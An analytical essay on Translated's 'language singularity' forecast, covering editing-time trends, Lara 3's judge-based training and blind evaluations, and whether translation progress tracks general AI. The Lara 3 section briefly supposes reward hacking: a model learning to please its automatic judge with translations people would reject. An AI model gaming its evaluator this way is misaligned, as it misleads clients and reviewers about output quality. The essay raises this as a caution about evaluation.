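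The slowdown is believable partly because it contradicted the company's own forecasts. But Trombetti also used the talk to present DVPS, and the case for that project is stronger if current models have reached a limit.

Part of the flattening may come from how the average was calculated. Scaleway does not specify whether the 2025 curve also left out unedited sentences. If it did, a better engine could have removed easy sentences from the average by translating them well enough to need no editing, leaving the slower ones.

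Translated did not update all of its material. Its undated web page *What Changes for Translators When AI Handles the First Draft* still describes a linear decline in TTE "for over a decade". The page presents Lara as already in daily use, so it can't be older than late 2024.

### The countdown in the press

News sites reported the original forecast as a number of years remaining. Futurism reported that Translated's data put the singularity within seven years. In March 2026, three months after Trombetti's talk in Paris, the Spanish news site OKDiario gave the figure as four years in *This singularity could arrive in just four years* (2026). Seven years from the start of 2023 and four years from early 2026 both end in 2030, so the number had shrunk only because time had passed.

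OKDiario still gave about 2 seconds per word as the figure for "today". The average would have fallen to about 1.1 seconds by 2026 if the linear trend had held. If the average was still 2 seconds, it had not improved in four years, and the trend would no longer support a date four years away. The article more likely repeated the 2022 figure. Either way, the figure is not evidence of progress since the announcement.

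### Lara 3

Translated announced Lara 3 on July 30, 2026, with a new training method it calls "learning by doing". Earlier models learned by imitation. For each source sentence, training pushed the model toward one reference translation, even though several others might have been just as good. Translated's *Introducing Lara 3* (2026) explains that Lara 3 begins the same way and then goes through a practice phase:

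1. The model produces several translations of a sentence, with different wording, tone and style.
2. An automatic judge evaluates each one, down to whether a particular word is right in its context.
3. Training reinforces the choices that scored well and corrects the ones the judge marked as errors.

The cycle repeats millions of times. Translated built the judge from the standards, reasoning and corrections of professional reviewers.

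From this description, the method looks like a form of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from scores on its own attempts. A year earlier, Trombetti had told Localization Today that he wanted a new kind of learning, different from reinforcement learning, in which machines learn while doing the task. Lara 3's method is more limited because the model finishes this training before it translates anything for a customer.

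A model trained against an automatic judge can learn to produce whatever the judge scores highly, including translations that a person would reject. Blind human evaluations are therefore especially important for Lara 3.

Translated did carry out such an evaluation, covering 16,800 translations from English into the 21 languages its customers request most. As in the first Lara evaluation, a translation counted as accurate if at least two of three professionals approved it. The general texts came from the WMT25 competition, and Translated supplied the travel, technology and finance texts. On the product page, Translated compares Lara 3 with Google Translate, DeepL and two general-purpose models, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

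Lara 3 came first. On the WMT25 texts, it clearly beat Google and DeepL but, by Translated's own account, only edged out the two general-purpose models. Its lead was larger on the business texts. In a separate press release, Translated (2026) attributed this to Lara's ability to adapt automatically to a customer's terminology, context and style. Neither announcement specifies whether the other systems received the same glossaries and style guides, so the larger lead may reflect better information as well as a better model.

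If the 16,800 translations were spread evenly over five systems and 21 languages, each system had 160 per language. A score of 70% from 160 translations has a margin of error of about 7 percentage points, so a narrow lead in one language could easily be chance. A lead in nearly all 21 languages is much less likely to be chance. In July, Translated reported first place in all 21 language pairs on the business texts. In October, its *What's New?* (2026) gave 20 of 21, without explaining the difference.

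Again, the comparison did not include human translations, so it cannot show that Lara 3 has reached human parity. Adding them would have been fairly easy for some languages, since WMT25 had already collected professional translations of the same texts. The company's chart runs from 50 to 80%, which suggests that the reviewers rejected at least a fifth of even the best system's translations.

Lara 3 is stronger on speed and cost. Translated reported that Lara 3 processed 23 times as many characters per second as Claude Fable 5, and 3.75 times as many for the same budget. It was only 13% cheaper than GPT-5.6 Sol by the second measure. The company did not claim that Lara 3 had reached the language singularity, and neither launch announcement uses the term.

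### 2027 or 2028

Trombetti gave a new date in *Translated*, an interview with the business news site Pulse 2.0. The interview is undated, but it mentions the July launch of Lara 3 and appeared around August 2026. He said success would mean reaching language singularity across all major language pairs by 2027 or 2028. This date is several years earlier than the one he had given in Paris, and it seems to apply to a wider range of languages than in 2023.

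Trombetti also described a different target, "AI-assisted translation indistinguishable in quality from top human translators working alone". In November 2025 the company's list of services had distinguished "AI translations" from "AI-assisted professional translations", in which a professional works with the machine. If he meant the second, the new target is much easier. A good translator can turn a flawed machine translation into an excellent one, so the two together could match top professionals long before the machine does alone. He may have been speaking loosely, but the 2027 or 2028 date can't simply be treated as an update to the early 2030s forecast.

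Elsewhere in the Pulse 2.0 interview, Trombetti used the original definition, based on checking time, and said the company expected its next model to meet it. "We're almost there," he said, adding that the challenge was no longer technological. Eight months earlier, he had blamed the slowdown on the basic design of language models. Lara 3 may have changed his mind, but he gave no new editing times to support the earlier date.

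Translated made Lara 3 generally available on October 16, 2026, and released a reasoning version the next day. According to Translated, the reasoning version cuts errors nearly in half. Neither announcement mentions the language singularity or compares the model with the top 1% of professionals, the standard that Translated, on its product page, expected the new Lara to meet by 2026.

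## Whether translation measures progress toward general AI

In Slator's *Translated CEO Marco Trombetti on their Singularity in AI research* (2022), Trombetti said the company had used its data on editing times to predict how fast AI was approaching singularity "in general, not just in the language". He told the business publication Digital CxO that general AI would probably come soon after the language singularity.

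His argument, as he and the company have made it since 2022, has three steps:

1. Language is the most human ability and the hardest for a machine to learn.
2. A machine cannot translate without error unless it has an accurate model of the world.
3. A machine that closes the gap with professional translators must therefore be close to general AI, so the speed at which the gap closes shows how fast general AI is approaching.

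In 2022 Translated wrote that translation needs accurate modeling of reality "more so than any other narrow AI" (AI built for a single task). In 2025 Trombetti told Localization Today that the machine's representation of the world "needs to be perfect".

Trombetti contrasted his method with that of the futurist Ray Kurzweil, who, he said, estimated how much computing power and data general AI would require. Trombetti preferred to follow a measured result: "we don't know what is needed, this is what is happening." His method avoids guessing how much computation intelligence takes, but it assumes that the curve ends at general AI, and editing times can't test that assumption.

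### Two meanings of singularity

The language singularity concerns how long it takes to check a translation. The technological singularity is the older and much broader idea that machines will surpass human intelligence and change will become too fast to predict. According to Popular Science's *The End Is A.I*, the computer scientist and novelist Vernor Vinge predicted in 1993 that people would have the means to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years, and that the human era would end shortly after. Kurzweil expects human-level AI in 2029 and the singularity in 2045, according to *Machines of Loving Grace* (2025). On his timeline, even a correct date for general AI would be 16 years too early for the singularity.

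In MultiLingual's *The approaching singularity*, Trombetti distinguished the language singularity from singularity in AI, which he described as the point where machines are more intelligent than humans. But in the same answer he went well beyond what faster proofreading could be expected to bring, predicting one of the biggest changes for humanity ever, after which people would create wealth from energy instead of from their own time.

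The company's publicity did not distinguish between the two either. Both of its 2022 announcements had "Singularity in AI" in the title, and journalists understood the phrase in its usual sense. Protothema's *Humanity may reach Singularity within just 7 years, trend shows* (2023) defined singularity as the moment AI passes beyond human control and presented Translated's measure as a sign that it was approaching. According to PC Gamer's *Machine translation startup predicts humanity's impending obsolescence*, the company believed the technological singularity would probably follow once its AI matched a human translator. Mindplex's short item *Researchers claim that artificial intelligence may reach the singularity* (2023) repeated the seven-year figure but added that machines would not be free of human control by 2030.

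### The AI-complete idea

In *The march towards AI singularity and why it matters*, Vashee called translation "AI-complete" and therefore a good proxy for general AI. He credited the view to "many experts" but named none.

In 1960 the philosopher Yehoshua Bar-Hillel used the sentence "The box was in the pen" to argue that fully automatic, high-quality translation was not feasible. A reader who knows that a child has been looking for a toy box takes "pen" to mean a playpen, because a toy box does not fit inside a writing pen. Bar-Hillel thought a machine would need an encyclopedia of such facts, and he considered compiling one hopeless. AI researchers later expressed a similar idea with the term "AI-complete," which describes problems that a machine could solve only if it could solve the rest of AI as well.

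The term "AI-complete" is modeled on "NP-complete", from computer science. A fast method for any NP-complete problem would give a fast method for every problem in a large class called NP, and mathematicians prove this by showing how to convert the other problems into that one. Nobody has such a proof for translation, but there is an informal argument. In some English sentences, "it" could refer to either of two nouns, and the right choice depends on a fact about physics, law or cooking. A translator working into French may have to choose between *il* and *elle*, which requires knowing that fact. Such sentences can depend on facts about nearly any subject, so a machine that never failed on them would have to know almost everything.

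This argument makes Translated's claim about world models plausible for the hardest sentences, but it does not apply to ordinary ones. Even NP-complete problems are often easy in practice because the worst cases rarely come up, and companies solve large scheduling problems of this kind every day.

### Hard sentences in an easy average

Most paid translation doesn't seem to need general intelligence. By December 2022, according to Trombetti's interview with Slator, Airbnb was showing machine translations by default for 700 million reviews and 7 million listings in 62 languages, while people translated about 1% of its content. Airbnb evidently found machine translation good enough for the rest, though the system was not general AI.

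An average over such text says little about hard sentences. Suppose 2% of the words are in sentences that need real understanding and take 8 seconds per word to fix, while all the others take 1 second per word:

$$0.98 \times 1 + 0.02 \times 8 = 1.14 \text{ seconds per word.}$$

A machine that also solved every hard sentence would average 1.00 second per word, 0.14 seconds less than one that failed them all. The published average fell by more than that in a typical year. Translated also removed sentences that took more than 10 seconds per word, partly because it suspected they were unusually complex. Those may be the sentences that would test whether the machine has a model of the world.

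Translators have given examples of problems that such an average can hide. *More on AI Translation* (languagehat, 2025) quotes Victoria Livingstone, who used to check translations into English. She says Google Translate once turned the asthma program of HIP, a health insurance plan, into "asthma of the hip" in Spanish. ChatGPT later got that phrase right but translated "Imagine water pollution as rubber duckies" literally. Livingstone's colleague from Mexico City had found the literal version bizarre because the rubber duck is an icon in the United States but not in Mexico, and Livingstone believes they wrote "toys" instead.

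The same post quotes an example from the literary translator Daniel Hahn, "T'es fatigué, toi?" It means "Are you tired?", but the French also reveals one character's gender and, in Hahn's novel, a shift from formal to informal speech. English can't convey all of that as briefly, so the translator must decide what to lose. Knowing more about the world helps with that decision but doesn't produce a single correct answer, so "translating without error" is an unclear endpoint.

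Trombetti has also argued that translation is an unusually strict test because its errors show at once. "If you hallucinate in translation, you make everyone laugh," he said in Paris, according to Scaleway. This is partly true at Translated, where professionals check much of the output, but mostly false for ordinary readers, since people who need a translation often can't read the original. Colliander (2026), in *AI översätter en biljon ord i månaden*, reports experts' warnings that the more natural AI translations sound, the harder it is to find the errors that matter. In Chain of Thought's *Does AI replace human translators?* (2026), Olga Beregovaya of the translation software company Smartling says that output in less-represented languages still reads fluently but has factual and cultural errors.

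### Was language the hardest ability?

The record so far suggests that parity in translation did not come last, or close to last, as it should have if language were the hardest ability for a machine. *REBEAL* (Kim, Park and Kim, 2026) re-examined evaluations at the Conference on Machine Translation in which experts marked every error. The human translation ranked first in five of six language pairs in 2022 and 2023, but in none of the three in 2024. Two of those three pairs, English–German and English–Spanish, have target languages that are included in Translated's own trend.

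Depending on the language pair, 19 to 87% of segments in the human translations contained at least one marked error, though the conference's broader evaluation in 2024 rated the human translations more favorably. Still, machines were clearly competitive with professionals by then, but they were not close to general AI. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, found that in March 2025 the best models succeeded half the time on tasks that take a skilled person about an hour. Most of these were software tasks.

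Trombetti himself writes in *The Dawn of Experience in AI* that language processing taught machines to reason but left their ability to act somewhat limited. If he is right, a machine could reach the language singularity and still be unable to do much of what people do.

Journalists raised the same doubt. *AI Can Hasten Human Singularity* (2025), a blog post that appears to reprint a Popular Mechanics article, objects that a machine with impressive language skills is not necessarily intelligent, and that researchers don't agree on what intelligence is. PC Gamer's writer doubted that progress in one area could predict an event with "thousands of facets".

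Translated's best reply, stronger than the argument about world models, is historical. In Translated's *Where AI Began* (2026), Trombetti says that modern AI was born in translation, which required machines to handle meaning, ambiguity and context. Researchers did invent the transformer, the type of neural network behind ChatGPT, for machine translation. Even if translation does not require general intelligence, progress in translation could therefore track progress in AI because both depend on the same designs, data and computing power. This argument holds only as long as translation and AI continue to advance together.

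### Translation slows while other abilities speed up

Translated's curve flattened around 2025, while other measures of AI kept rising, and some rose faster. Trombetti moved the expected date of the translation singularity back to the early 2030s.

METR's main measure is the time horizon, which *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) defines as the time humans typically need for tasks that an AI model completes with a 50% success rate. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026), Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues found that the time horizon was doubling about every 3.6 months, or growing roughly tenfold a year, and that it reached up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers.

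The same month, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. He found it with Claude, the company's AI, as Understanding AI reported in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (2026). The proof is written in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step, and Lean's community certified it as correct the next day in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

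METR also studied the pace of progress inside Anthropic. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports METR's estimate that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times, and that AI's own contribution to the research probably accounted for most of the acceleration. Theories of a technological singularity usually depend on AI speeding up the development of AI, so this estimate is far more relevant to the question than editing times are.

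| Measure | What it follows | Built-in limit | Recent trend |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time to Edit | Seconds per word to correct a translation | About one second | Decline slowed in 2025 |
| Time horizon | Length of tasks AI completes half the time | None | Doubling every 3.6 months |
| METR's study of Anthropic | Speed of capability gains | None | About twice the earlier rate |

The comparison is less dramatic because TTE has a floor near one second. Its decline had to slow at some point, however fast the machines improved, whereas a time horizon can grow indefinitely. The time horizon isn't a measure of general AI either, because it mostly covers software work, and METR had to estimate how long people would take on the longest tasks.

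By 2025 the relation between translation and general AI had also partly reversed, with advances in general AI improving translation. General-purpose models such as Gemini were winning translation competitions, and Lara 3, built for translation, only narrowly beat two of them on general texts. Progress in translation is therefore more likely to follow general progress than to be an early sign of it.

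### Trombetti's account of the slowdown

Trombetti interprets the flattening differently. He thinks translation has exposed limits in the design of language models that will affect other uses later, and he names three. Translated also said in December 2025 that translation reveals these limits "earlier than most AI applications".

Language models read and write text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed list. Trombetti says this tokenization introduces ambiguity. He would prefer models that take in raw bytes, so that the same system could learn from text, sound and sensor data without people first deciding how to divide them.

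Another is that models cannot reason while decoding, that is, while producing output one token at a time. His example is the Italian phrase "tre parole: non sei solo". A literal translation is "three words: you are not alone", but "you are not alone" has four words. A model writing from left to right outputs "three" before it has written the rest. A human interpreter counts while speaking and says "four words".

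Trombetti told Localization Today in 2025 that language models always get this wrong, and that models that write out their reasoning first reach the right answer only by chance. He named no models and gave no success rates. There seem to be no published results for the phrase on current models.

The example is weaker than it looks, though, because "Three words: you're not alone" solves it if a contraction counts as one word. A model that drafts the sentence before answering can also count the words and change "three" to "four" without relying on luck. Some planning happens even without a draft. Anthropic's researchers found in 2025 that Claude 3.5 Haiku, when writing rhymed verse, chose possible rhyme words before it began the line. Drafting takes time, which matters to a company that wants a translation within half a second, but the delay doesn't mean the model is unable to reason.

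The limit he considers most important is that models learn only from what people have already done. He said such a machine could match humanity's collective knowledge but not exceed it. One of his examples of what it could not do was solve a mathematics problem that nobody in the world could solve. Sixteen months later, Claude helped prove the Riemann hypothesis.

That result is strong evidence against the idea that today's language models had reached a general limit. It is more favorable to Trombetti's proposed remedy, which was for machines to learn by doing. He wanted something other than reinforcement learning, but the two approaches are closely related, and reinforcement learning has driven the recent gains in mathematics and coding.

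Results in translation and mathematics may differ because of how easily success can be checked. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), summarizing a report in MIT Technology Review, explains that reinforcement learning works best where a computer can verify success, and is harder to apply where success is ill-defined. METR's own tests showed the same divide. When models designed new AI evaluations, METR's staff judged none of them useful, and the models graded philosophical arguments less well than people did.

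Computers can't check translations as reliably as they can check proofs. Kim and colleagues tested automatic scoring by replacing names in the human reference translation, for example changing the painter Vicente Siso to Pablo Picasso. Even the two most robust scoring programs then gave the same machine translation a higher score than before about a quarter of the time. A model trained on such scores would receive misleading feedback about the kind of factual error that matters to a client.

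This explanation fits the evidence better than Trombetti's, since it accounts for both the slowdown in translation and the acceleration in mathematics. He is still partly right, because translation may well be an early warning for other work that depends on judgment, such as editing, teaching or choosing a research question, where mathematical results can overstate AI's ability. But translation then measures only one difficult part of general AI.

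Trombetti's practical response is DVPS, which Translated launched in May 2025, about six months before he reported the slowdown in Paris. Translated's *Introducing DVPS* (2025) lists 20 partners in nine countries, including Oxford, ETH Zurich and the Alan Turing Institute. The partners aim to build models that learn by interacting with the physical world as well as from text. The company's main example is live translation in a crowded, noisy room, where a person can use gaze, distance and the direction of the sound to work out who is speaking, but an audio-only system can't. The partners also plan to apply the models to heart disease and flood prediction.

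The approach makes sense for translation, because machines have done relatively badly on speech and on documents that come with video or images. But it is hard to reconcile with the original argument. If translating text well already required a nearly perfect model of the world, a system close to parity should not need cameras and sensors to acquire one. Trombetti calls DVPS basic research with no guarantee of success. If its models cut editing times on plain text where larger language models do not, that would support his diagnosis for translation, but it would not explain why progress in mathematics sped up without such models.
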